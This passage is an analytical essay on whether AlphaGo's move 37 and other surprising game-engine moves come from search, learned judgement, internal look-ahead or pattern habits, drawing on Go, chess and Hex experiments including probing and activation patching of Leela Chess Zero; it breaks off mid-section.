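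Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Cornell, supports part of this account. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), she basically agrees with an AlphaGo engineer who says in the documentary that it is "really a very, very simple program". The engineer was talking about commentators who had started to call AlphaGo "he" and "she", not about move 37. Dean means that the team built AlphaGo from fairly standard parts, which most of her students would know. She also writes that pattern recognition alone does not lead to superhuman play. As evidence, she reports that a network trained only to imitate people won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that searched without deep learning and rarely beat the strongest amateurs. She doesn't claim that the search found move 37.

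The search also looked further ahead than people often suppose. In the documentary, a team member reading the search data during the first game in Seoul says that the deepest line is typically more than 50 moves long and often more than 60. From move 37, a line of that length would end around move 90 or 100. That is after moves 63 and 69, when AlphaGo took up the points on the right side that gave P10 much of its use, though before the fight came near the stone at move 112. But the search explores the fewest alternatives along its deepest line, which it reaches only by assuming the replies it rates most likely. One different reply from Lee would have made the rest of the line irrelevant, so nobody could have justified P10 by pointing to it.

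The search also needs a way to evaluate the positions it reaches. Bailey argues that for P10 this must have been the value network, because the fast games that AlphaGo played out to the end used a policy that imitated people and so could not have revealed the merit of a move that people would never play. This doesn't quite follow, since a policy that imitates people might never place a stone at P10 and yet make good use of one that was already there. Still, the value network is the likelier source, because it had learned from self-play. If it was the source, the search explored P10 and collected evaluations of the positions that followed, but those evaluations came from learned judgement.

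### Judgement that deserves the name intuition

The history of computer Go is the best argument for learned judgement. In the 1990s, programs built around search overtook the best people at chess, draughts and Othello, but remained weak at Go. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver*, Silver recalls that when a million-dollar prize for beating a professional expired in 2000, the strongest program had just lost to a nine-year-old who gave it nine free moves. He thinks programs were weak mainly because nobody knew how to give a computer a Go player's ability to look at the stones and sense who owns which area and who is winning. Neural networks were the new ingredient in AlphaGo, since programmers had already been using tree search in Go for about a decade.

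In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner divides AlphaGo into a "reflective" tree search and "intuitive" networks, and credits the networks for its strength. Earlier programs such as Pachi, CrazyStone and Zen used the same kind of search but were far weaker. Playing without search, AlphaGo's policy network beat Pachi in 85% of games, although Pachi simulated more than 100,000 games before every move. Buckner compares this with Simon's point about chess masters who play many opponents at once, which Simon and Fernand Gobet supported with a 1996 study of grandmasters.

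Buckner's explanation of the networks' success starts from a puzzle about general ideas. The philosopher John Locke wondered how one idea of a triangle could cover every triangle, since it can be neither equilateral nor scalene. Go players have a similar problem with words like "influence" and "stability", which they use to explain their moves but cannot define as any fixed arrangement of stones. Buckner proposes that the layers of a network solve this problem gradually. Each layer makes the representation of an example depend a little less on irrelevant differences, such as the angle of a chair in a photograph, until very different-looking examples of the same thing have similar representations. A network that does this with Go positions has learned something like the concept of influence and can apply it to new arrangements of stones.

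The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that AlphaGo could have found P10 without search. As Dean points out, Pachi was not a strong opponent by professional standards. The policy that beat it had also been improved by self-play, while AlphaGo's search took its priors from the policy that imitated people. The improved policy still influenced AlphaGo's judgement, because the value network learned from games that this policy played against itself.

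Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, came to the same view of the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying that he had thought the program was a machine "based on probability calculation" until the move convinced him that it was creative. AlphaGo was calculating probabilities when it chose P10, but Lee seems to be contrasting working out the odds of known ideas with having a new one. Ten years later he described AI's abilities more narrowly. Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) reports his view that AI has overwhelming ability within a limited domain, while people set the direction and the philosophy.

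Hassabis has used the word "intuition" about AlphaGo from the beginning. Thompson (2016), in *Artificial general intelligence*, summarises a lecture that Hassabis gave at MIT. In Thompson's wording, Hassabis's working definitions are that intuition is implicit knowledge that cannot be expressed and creativity is combining knowledge to produce novel ideas. The definition of intuition is close to Simon's idea of recognition, but it is too easy for a Go program to satisfy. AlphaGo could not express anything, so its blunders were as inexpressible as its best moves. To count as knowledge, a judgement must be reliably right and not merely unexplained.

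In his anniversary essay, Hassabis also credits AlphaGo with "incredible foresight" for move 37, because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place a hundred or so moves later. In a Fast Company interview, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), he said more cautiously that it was "almost as if" AlphaGo had put the stone there for that purpose. The cautious wording is better, because a value network can rate a stone's placement highly without containing any plan for using the stone.

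In a 2019 interview with MIT Technology Review, Silver described his favourite example from chess, a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth, while Stockfish's evaluation showed Stockfish winning comfortably. Silver thinks Stockfish's human-written rules made it hard for the program to evaluate a position fundamentally different from those its programmers had in mind. AlphaZero had developed its own standards, by which the position was worth more than the pawns. AlphaZero was also searching, so the game does not isolate the network's contribution, but a search that used different standards to evaluate the positions at the end of its lines would have kept the pawns.

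### Whether "creative" is the right word

The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Hassabis similarly says that anyone can play an original move in Go by playing at random, so originality counts only when the move is also effective. Move 37 was novel and surprising. Its value is less exceptional, because David Wu's engines rate several other moves about equally highly, but Boden's definition requires only that an idea be valuable, and a move as good as the best alternatives meets that requirement.

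The main objection to this test is that it ignores how the product came about. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) discusses a version of this objection by Mark Runco, a creativity researcher. Runco requires that the creator intend the work and express their own motives in it. He calls the output of AI systems "pseudo-creativity" because they do not find their own problems and have no wish to solve them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds that a creator must be able to understand and judge what it has made.

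Budd and Scarfe answer Runco with an analogy adapted from the physicist Richard Feynman: a jet flies by a very different process from an albatross, but nobody calls it pseudo-flying. They regard move 37 as an authentic discovery because it originated in AlphaGo and not in anything that people had shown it. This is a good reply to the idea that a creative process must resemble a human one. It is less effective on intention, because AlphaGo's only aim was to win at Go, and its engineers chose that aim. Hassabis accepts a similar limit, calling the move creative but "not true out-of-the-box creativity", for which a system would have to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go. AlphaGo meets about half of Mitchell's condition, because it evaluated move 37 against the alternatives before playing it but could not have explained what was good about it.

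In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher of science Marta Halina takes her standard for insight from research on animals. The first time they see meat hanging from a long string, some ravens pull up a length of string, hold it down with a foot, and repeat until they reach the meat. Psychologists who call this insight suppose that the bird has gone through the actions in its head first. Halina identifies two abilities behind such behaviour: trying out actions mentally before performing them, and a general understanding of how things work, which carries over to new situations.

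Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability but not the second. Its tree search tries out moves without committing the program to any of them, and the bonus for neglected moves takes it beyond what the policy network recommends. But everything it has learned applies to only one version of one game. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. People can adjust to this rule in a minute, but AlphaGo could not play the game. Silver conceded this point in 2019, saying that a person does not need another 2,000 years to learn a game whose rules have changed.

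Halina nevertheless sees a compelling case for crediting AlphaGo with what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the space of ideas in which people think about a problem. Human players learn Go through proverbs and standard sequences, which make the game easier to learn and remember but also make some moves hard to take seriously. Players learned from AlphaGo's moves that many of these conventions were wrong. Budd and Scarfe credit AlphaGo only with exploratory creativity, which means finding new possibilities inside an existing space.

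Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "space". Halina follows Boden, who defines a space as a way of thinking shared by a group of people, and AlphaGo plainly changed how Go players think. Budd and Scarfe use the word for whatever the rules of the game allow, which a program that only plays Go can never leave. Both sides agree that AlphaGo could do nothing outside Go. The choice of word also doesn't settle which part of the program deserves the praise. Halina attributes AlphaGo's flexibility largely to the search, which Buckner dismisses as a traditional brute-force method.

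### Look-ahead within a single pass

The raw network may work through some of a move's consequences as the position passes through its many layers, although from outside it seems to evaluate the position without doing so. Early layers might identify a promising move, later ones the opponent's best reply, and still later ones a strong answer to that reply. The last layers would then raise the probability of the first move because the answer works. Erik Jenner and colleagues argued in 2024 that this process, called learned look-ahead, occurs in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero.

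Nobody programs a network to work out replies in advance, but there is a good reason why training might produce this ability. In the AlphaZero design, training adjusts the policy network to match the conclusions of a search. In some positions a move is good only because of one particular reply three half-moves later, and a nearly identical position lacks that reply. A network that relies on appearances will get one of the two wrong. Training will therefore favour any adjustment that helps the network work out the reply, since it can then get both right.

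The number of layers limits how far such look-ahead can go. AlphaGo's policy network had 12 layers, according to Halina. If following a sequence of moves takes at least one layer per half-move, that network could not have followed one from move 37 to move 63, which came 26 half-moves later. AlphaGo Zero's 39 or 79 layers could allow longer sequences, but information in that network spreads across the board only one line per layer, so a sequence that jumps from one side to the other would use up the layers quickly. A network might need fewer layers if it treated a familiar sequence as a single unit.

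Look-ahead inside the network could therefore explain a short sacrifice by itself, but hardly a stone whose use becomes clear only 50 or 100 moves later. To choose such a move, the network would have to look a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting position, much as the tree search does on a larger scale. Look-ahead would thus replace only part of the explanation based on intuition.

### A very large bundle of habits

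Silver built a simple example of the fourth kind of program as a doctoral student, before researchers used deep neural networks for Go. His program learned by playing against itself which patterns of stones tended to go with winning, then chose moves that led to the best combination of them. It played well enough to beat Silver. On the habit account, AlphaGo's networks do much the same thing on an enormous scale, with countless crude rules of the form "where the stones look roughly like this, favour that" that are usually right when added together.

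This account can explain move 37. In the self-play games, pressing down on an opponent's stone in somewhat similar surroundings was associated with winning slightly more often than people would have guessed. The program learned several habits of this kind, and after move 36 they happened to favor P10, so no part of the program had to contain a reason specific to that position.

The best evidence that such moves come from habits is the way the programs fail. Before the match, a member of the AlphaGo team says in the documentary that the program knew most of Go extremely well but had "tricky lumps of knowledge" that it understood very poorly. In one of these, it could mistake a dead group of stones for a living one, and the team found it very hard to predict when this would happen. A person who understood what keeps a group alive would be unlikely to judge thousands of difficult groups correctly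 and then fail completely on another, but a collection of habits could easily do so if the position triggered the wrong ones.

Budd and Scarfe come close to this view, though they credit AlphaZero with some concrete understanding of chess. They observe that a grandmaster who understands a winning line also knows why it would fail in a position that looks similar. AlphaZero's search never examines such a position, because it explores only positions that can follow from the one on the board. Budd and Scarfe also show how hard it is to tell a concept from a good imitation of it. For example, the concepts "the king is in check" and "the king is in check and no four queens form a square" give the same result in practically every chess position that has ever occurred. A network could have learned either one, and only a very strange position would reveal which.

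Researchers who study animals are familiar with this difficulty, and Halina gives the example of a crow named Betty. After another crow flew off with the hooked wire Betty needed to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube, she bent a straight wire into a hook. This looked like clear insight. But she sometimes made a hook and then put the wrong end of the wire into the tube, and researchers later found that wild crows of her species routinely make hooked tools. Betty may have understood hooks or may have been following a routine, and one brilliant performance could not show which. A single brilliant move can't settle that question for a game engine either.

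Habits and intuition are also compatible, since Simon's rules linking cues to actions would make up a bundle of habits. The disagreement is over what the cues are. If the network responds to what makes a move good, as Buckner believes, its judgement should carry over to unfamiliar positions, but if it responds instead to features that merely tend to accompany good moves, its judgement will fail where those features accompany bad ones.

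### What each account predicts

Three kinds of experiment provide evidence about these accounts. Researchers can record which move the raw network selects before any search. They can alter the activations that seem to represent a future move and see whether the choice of current move changes. They can also test the program on positions unlike those it trained on.

| Account | Raw network's choice | Disturbing represented future moves | Strange positions |
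|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds the move | Low probability, which only the search overcomes | Little effect, since the future moves are in the search tree | Sound where the search reads far enough to correct the network |
| Learned judgement | Policy or value network favours the move at once | Little effect | Sound where familiar principles still apply |
| Look-ahead inside the network | Favours the move at once, mainly where it depends on a short sequence | The choice changes | Sound where a short sequence decides, doubtful elsewhere |
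| Bundle of habits | Favours the move if similar ones did well in training | Little effect, since any such representation is a by-product | Sudden large errors with no loss of confidence |

The result of the first experiment depends on which network researchers test. AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 almost no chance, as the search account predicts. KataGo's much higher figure is also compatible with that account, because its network learned from its own earlier searches. Search may first find a move that the network later learns to suggest, so the move's source can differ between the program that first learned to play such moves and the program that plays them now.

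The policy network's output is also only half of what the program has learned. The value network might rate the position after P10 highly even though the policy network gives the move almost no probability. With the original program, DeepMind could check this by placing a black stone on each empty point in turn and running the value network once on each resulting position. If P10 ranked near the top, learned judgement was enough to find it. If its rating rose only after the search had followed ten or twenty replies, the search contributed something that the network could not detect from the position alone.

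The second experiment separates look-ahead from the other three accounts, but only for the positions that researchers test. The same network might look ahead when a chess king is under attack and rely on habit in a quiet Go opening, so a positive result for one would be weak evidence about the other. The experiment also disturbs the network, since reading its activations alone would not establish look-ahead. They may contain information about later moves simply because those moves tend to accompany the current good move.

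Learned judgement and habit are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they give the same answers in all ordinary positions. A failure in a strange position does not by itself show which one is at work. Budd and Scarfe note that fast, instinctive human thinking also works well only in familiar situations, so we should expect some failures from intuition too. The size of the error matters, as does how small a change in the position caused it. If more search corrects the error, the program plays soundly in such positions because it calculates ahead. If it doesn't, the search is passing on the value network's mistake, as it probably did after Lee's wedge in the fourth game.

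## How much the search adds to the network's first choice

In both Go and chess, an engine's raw network is much weaker than the full program, as we would expect if search finds the surprising moves. We would also expect the raw network to give those moves a low probability, but sometimes it doesn't.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

In 2017 Silver and colleagues entered two versions of AlphaGo Zero in an internal tournament. The full program, with five seconds a move, earned a rating of 5,185 Elo, while the raw network, playing without search, earned 3,055. At a gap of 2,130 points, the raw network would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. No match could measure that directly, so the ratings must depend on results against programs of intermediate strength, and the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

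The raw network was still a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Its expected score against that version was about 37%.

The comparison also overstates how much search adds, because part of the gain comes from the network's estimate of who is winning. The full program used both that estimate and the policy output, while the raw player used only the policy output. A participant in the 2017 mailing-list thread *So I am reading that residual networks are simply better than normal* suggested that the 2,000-point gain "may just mean the value network is simply very good".

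Silver and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, changing the network while keeping the search rule the same. They trained four network designs on the same self-play games and ran AlphaGo Zero's search with each one for five seconds a move. Using the newer paired layers instead of those in the network that had played Lee Sedol added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, partly because the merged network ran faster. Together, the two changes added about 1,200 points with the same search rule and time per move.

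### The same comparison in chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each played in three forms. The first form played the move with the highest prior. The second looked one half-move ahead, playing the legal move that led to the position the value network rated worst for the opponent. The third used tree search with 400 rounds per move.

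| Engine | Policy output only | Value output only | Tree search, 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Switching from the policy to the value output closed about 31% of the gap between the raw policy and the full search for AlphaZero, and 22% for Leela. The mailing-list suggestion was partly right, at least for chess, but most of the gain still required searching a tree of continuations. The table probably understates what search adds in a serious game, because AlphaZero at its match speed would finish 400 rounds in five thousandths of a second.

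The table also shows how far networks had improved. Leela's value output without tree search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 rounds.

These gaps don't measure how many long-horizon moves the search finds. A rating depends on the results of whole games, and a single tactical oversight can lose a game. Search is especially good at preventing such oversights. On 10,000 chess puzzles, most of which have short forced solutions, AlphaZero's raw policy solved 56.1%, and 400 rounds of search raised that to 95.6%. The same amount of search raised Leela's success rate from 88.6% to 99.6%.

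The Leela team found one possible source of such oversights inside a network. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes a component that seems to track which enemy pieces can move to a given square. In one position it treated a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is not a knight's move away. The team thinks the component looks for a piece of the right type at any distance that some piece could cover, even if that type can't. A tree search generates moves from the rules of chess, so it can correct such a mistake within a move or two.

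### A better network inside the same engine

Leela's newer networks are transformers, a design in which every part of the input can use information directly from every other part. In the older design, which AlphaGo Zero also used, information needed at least seven steps to cross a chessboard. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and adjusts the links between squares to the position, so that a rook's square can be closely tied to another at the far end of an open line.

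Without search, the new network's policy rated 2,374, and that of an older Leela network of about the same size rated 2,096. Monroe and colleagues put both networks into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. At the shortest limit, the engine with the new network won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931, a gain of 112 rating points. The gain was 111 points with twice the time and 105 with four times the time, each with a margin of error of 7.

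The newer network's 278-point advantage in raw policy shrank to about 110 points in the full engine. The most likely reason is that search corrects many of the older network's mistakes, so avoiding them gives the newer network less of an advantage. However, the two figures come from different kinds of match, and frequent draws between strong engines also reduce rating differences.

Four times as much thinking time narrowed the difference between the engines by only seven points, which could be chance, so extra search seems to have done little to make up for weaker judgement. Some of the remaining advantage may come from speed, because the new network needs about 40% less computation per position and the games were played against the clock. Even so, the engine's strength clearly depended on what the network had learned. For comparison, Stockfish's developers gained only about 46 points in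 14 months at this level of play.

With networks of this design, Leela won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online competition for chess programs. It beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout cup and won two tournaments of about 40 engines each. Short events leave more room for luck than long matches, and Monroe and colleagues still write that Stockfish is generally considered the strongest engine. In the championship's Season 23 final, Leela had won only 2 pairs of games against Stockfish and lost 19. According to Lc0, it won 5 and lost 9 in Seasons 24 and 25.

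### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a chess network that plays without a tree search. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations from about 530 million positions, which would take one copy of Stockfish 24 years of continuous work. The network learned to predict these evaluations. During a game, it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

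The largest version, with 270 million adjustable numbers, reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people. It also solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles. Memory cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

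Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, objected that the search had only moved to an earlier stage. His *Grand-master Level Chess without Search* (2024) estimates that Stockfish examines about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds, so each number the network learned from came from a large search by an expert program. The post *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* similarly describes the network as imitating an oracle that plays like Stockfish with 50 milliseconds a move. Its author had doubted the network's strength, but accepted the claim after the researchers replied with unpublished results.

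Goldberg adds that the program still uses some search when it plays. In a completely winning position, many moves have an estimated chance of winning close to 100%, and the network may keep switching between them without ever giving checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all score above 99%. Goldberg's objection to the phrase "without search" is fair, but it hardly affects the question of long-horizon moves, because Stockfish is used only after the game is practically won.

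The objection about training is more important, and Ruoss and colleagues largely accept it. Their term "amortized planning" means doing the computation-heavy planning in advance and reusing the results in later decisions. The experiment shows that a single evaluation of a new position can produce much of what a search would have found there, but not that a network could have become this strong without anyone searching. AlphaZero's policy network also learned from searches, which AlphaZero ran itself.

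Such a network is limited by its teacher. DeepMind's network rated 2,299 in the researchers' tournament, 412 points below the 50-millisecond Stockfish that supplied its training data, and Ruoss and colleagues think the method is unlikely to produce a network much stronger than its teacher. If 50 milliseconds is too short for Stockfish to find the long-term value of a good move, the training data will undervalue that move. In self-play, the teacher improves along with the network. In a puzzle comparison by Lc0 (2024), the first choice of Leela's best policy network was correct more often than the move DeepMind's network chose after rating every legal move.

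Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping its total size the same. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four and 81.3% with sixteen, and did not improve beyond that. They note that extra layers could let a network carry out more steps of a search internally. Extra layers could equally help it recognise more complicated patterns, so this result is consistent with learned look-ahead but does not favour it over pattern recognition.

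### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much search a given amount of extra training can replace. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Hex was suitable because its rules stay the same on boards of any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 versions at different stages, and had those trained on the nine-by-nine board play with searches of 1 to 512 rounds.

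On that board, a program given ten times as much computation in training could keep the same rating with about one fifteenth of the computation during play. For example, if a program needed 450 rounds of search per move to reach a certain rating, it would need about 30 with ten times the training and a network of the same size, and about 2 with a hundred times the training. More training can't reduce the computation below a single evaluation per move, because the program is then no longer searching.

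Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because searching one position takes little computation by comparison. Jones's explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might occur. Training therefore takes more computation, but its results apply to every later move. The training games used a search of 64 rounds per move, so here too, training partly replaces search during play with search done earlier.

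Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have shown that a network had learned some key idea, but found none. Within the range where more training helped, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) compares this with similar results that Neumann and Gros obtained in Connect Four and Pentago. One would expect steady improvement from a growing collection of small habits, but also from a network that learned many separate ideas at different times, because a rating averages over thousands of games.

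The rate at which training can replace search applies to average playing strength in a small game. We can't use it to estimate how much training a network would need to suggest, without search, a particular move that previously took 450 rounds to find.

### Engines against exact answers

Ratings compare engines only with one another, but in a few kinds of position researchers can compare them with perfect play. When Romein and Bal solved the board game Awari, they found that the two best programs, which people had thought were almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

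Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on Go endgames. Late in a game, safe stones can divide the board into separate small regions. A solver can then work out the exact value of each region and combine the results, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long. The hardest test was 22 textbook puzzles in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna and Müller also used versions of the puzzles with clearer boundaries between regions, and 126 positions from perfectly played games. They compared how often a small, weak KataGo network and a large, strong one chose a winning move.

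| Test positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 rounds | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 textbook puzzles | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same with clearer boundaries | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |

On the two hard sets, a better network helped more than a short search, and the search helped the strong network more than the weak one. Husna and Müller then increased the search in steps up to 102,400 rounds. At that level, the weak network solved only about 60% of the hard puzzles, roughly what the strong network achieved with a single evaluation of each position. The strong network takes about fifty times as long to run, but that offsets only a small part of the difference in computation.

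With more search, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one puzzle with four winning moves, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 rounds but switched to a losing one when it searched longer, because it gave both winning and losing moves a high chance of success. A longer search adds more of these misleading evaluations to the average, and small errors then decide which move ranks first.

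In another puzzle, only K1 wins, but after 25,600 rounds the search had given almost all its visits to F11, a losing move. As with move 37, the search favored a move to which the policy network had given a low prior. A move that the search favors over the network's first choice is therefore not necessarily good.

KataGo was also better at finding a winning move than at finding the move that gained most locally. In positions from perfect games where one move had the largest local gain, the strong network with 100 rounds of search found a winning move 97.6% of the time but chose the move with the largest gain only 85% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that the engine has learned to win but has not learned small differences in the value of moves. This fits the way such networks learn, since a point that does not change who wins has little effect on the game results they learn from.

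Husna and Müller report that Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to test Leela in chess endgames with few pieces, and found that more training and deeper search were both very effective at increasing the number of correct moves. In some positions, though, a small search switched from the raw network's correct move to a wrong one. Some endgames with only five pieces were far too hard for the strongest network they tested, even with a deep search.

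All these tests use positions from the end of the game, where exact answers are available and a half-point or a single move can decide the result. In these positions, search usually improves on the network's first choice, but not always. The tests can't measure how often search improves a quiet move on an open board, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with.

### An unusual move as the network's first choice

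In August 2020 KataGo's developer, David Wu, posted a Go position on a forum under the name lightvector, in *Interesting top policy move*. He asked readers to find White's best move before he revealed it. The answer was a wedge between two black stones one space apart, an unusual move that was already the raw network's top choice. Without any search, the network gave the wedge a prior of 43%, and the next most likely move had only 16%.

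KataGo's network can suggest exceptional moves itself, rather than only supplying ordinary candidates and leaving search to pick out the exceptional ones, since it did not give the wedge a low prior. Searches during training may still have found such wedges first. Anyone with saved networks from successive stages of training could check whether the search preferred the wedge before the raw network did.

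Another participant, a 4-dan amateur, worked out when the wedge is a good idea. White should have stones at some distance on both sides of the black pair, and neither side should be much more important than the other. Black can threaten to capture the wedging stone from either side, but White is happy to lose something on that side and gain on the other. The participant searched old professional games for the pattern and predicted in five of them whether the wedge would be good. KataGo's evaluations, checked afterwards, broadly matched the prediction each time.

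The network's prior for the wedge varied widely between positions with the same local shape. In a game from 2002 the wedge was its first choice, with a prior of 17%, but in one from 1976 the prior was only 0.3%. In another game the raw network ranked a different move first, but a few rounds of search put the wedge on top. Five hand-picked examples are a small test, but they suggest that the network had learned something about the surrounding stones, whether as a general idea or as a set of more specific patterns.

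lightvector also mentions that the percentages change when the board is rotated or reflected, although this makes no difference to the game. At least some of the 43% must therefore be an accident of training. Nor is the wedge a clear case of a long-horizon move. Several readers found it, and an amateur could explain it in terms of Black's next few replies. The example shows that a network can prefer an unusual move at once, but not that it can do so when the benefit is 50 moves away.

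### Measuring how counter-intuitive a move is

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) measures how surprising a move is by comparing shallow and deep searches of the same position, which avoids relying on commentators' reactions. The shallow search stands in for a player's first impression, and the deep one gives a better estimate of the truth. A move counts as counter-intuitive if it looks bad in the shallow search and best in the deep one.

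The researchers considered several ways to quantify this, including the difference between the two evaluations and the total difference over a search. They compared the candidates against a collection of positions already known to be counter-intuitive and chose a weighted combination. The most important part was the critical depth, the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the right move.

A later project, Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, gives the score as

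0.8 · d / 50 − 0.1 · v / 9

where d is the critical depth, up to 50, and v is the value of any piece that the move captures, on a scale where a queen is worth 9. A position counts as counter-intuitive if the score is above 0.1. A move that captures nothing therefore qualifies from a depth of 7, while one that captures a queen needs a depth of 13. The second term makes sense because players look at captures first, so a winning capture is less surprising than a quiet winning move.

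Feng and colleagues found that only 2.1% of the puzzles on Lichess were counter-intuitive by their measure. They trained a network to generate new puzzles and rewarded it for high scores on the measure, which raised the share of its puzzles that qualified from 0.22% to 2.5%. Chess experts rated a selection of the generated puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than composed puzzles from a book. In one of the generated puzzles, White leaves both rooks undefended. After Black takes one, White gives up the other with a quiet queen move into the corner, and White's queen and bishop then have an attack that Black cannot stop. The experts' ratings suggest that the measure at least partly reflects what surprises people, although people had also helped select the puzzles the experts rated.

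The measure works less well for the moves that began this discussion. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, so even its shallow search includes learned judgement. If the network already rates a move highly, the critical depth will be low and the move will not count as counter-intuitive, even if it astonishes people. The same problem arises in Go with KataGo's wedge. The wedge was the network's own first choice, so a version of the measure based on KataGo would not class it as surprising. A better test of what surprises people would use a network trained to predict human moves, as AlphaGo's policy network was.

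Both projects also require a puzzle to have one clearly best move. That move must lead the second-best by more than 25 percentage points in winning chances, on the scale Selkee and colleagues define. Move 37 would fail this requirement by a wide margin because it had several about equally good alternatives.

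## Whether the network looks ahead before any search

When a network picks a surprising move without any tree search, it may have recognised a kind of position, or it may have worked out some of the replies as the position passed through its layers. Either process can produce the same move, so researchers have had to study the activations inside the network to tell them apart. Much of this work concerns Leela Chess Zero's policy network, run this way.

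### Two ways to study activations

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network represents the move that White will play on the next turn, a researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict White's move from them. If the probe also succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the move itself from activations that only record where the pieces stand. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

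Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds, which a successful probe can't show by itself. The researcher takes two positions that differ in one detail that changes the best move, such as an extra pawn. The researcher then runs the network on the original position but replaces some of its activations, such as those for one square at one layer, with the activations from the altered position. The remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the network's choice depended on information in the replaced activations.

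Researchers usually report the effect as a change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. A move with a probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Lowering the log odds by 1 reduces the probability to 27%, and lowering them by 2 reduces it to 12%.

### Puzzles that defeat a weaker network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million adjustable numbers. They did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, since people don't. They therefore searched for positions where rules of thumb would probably fail.

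The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three half-moves. They removed every puzzle in which a small Leela network, with 390,000 adjustable numbers, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. From the rest, they kept the puzzles in which the large network gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%. They required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that each puzzle had one definite line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

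Jenner and colleagues also used the tiny network to help choose the altered positions. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred variations by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. The researchers kept those that cut the large network's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed how the tiny network rated it. An enemy pawn that attacks the square where the winning move lands would usually fail this test, because even a crude network responds to that. The remaining alterations spoil the winning move for subtler reasons.

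### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In the main example, White checks the king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. In the altered position, an obstacle on h6, between h4 and the king, blocks the rook's check, so White would have given up the knight for nothing.

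Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the two positions differ only there. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect, because Leela computes a move's final score from the squares where the piece starts and lands. In the middle layers, h4 had the largest effect, although it is empty in the puzzle, no piece will land on it until White's next turn, and it isn't used directly to score the knight move.

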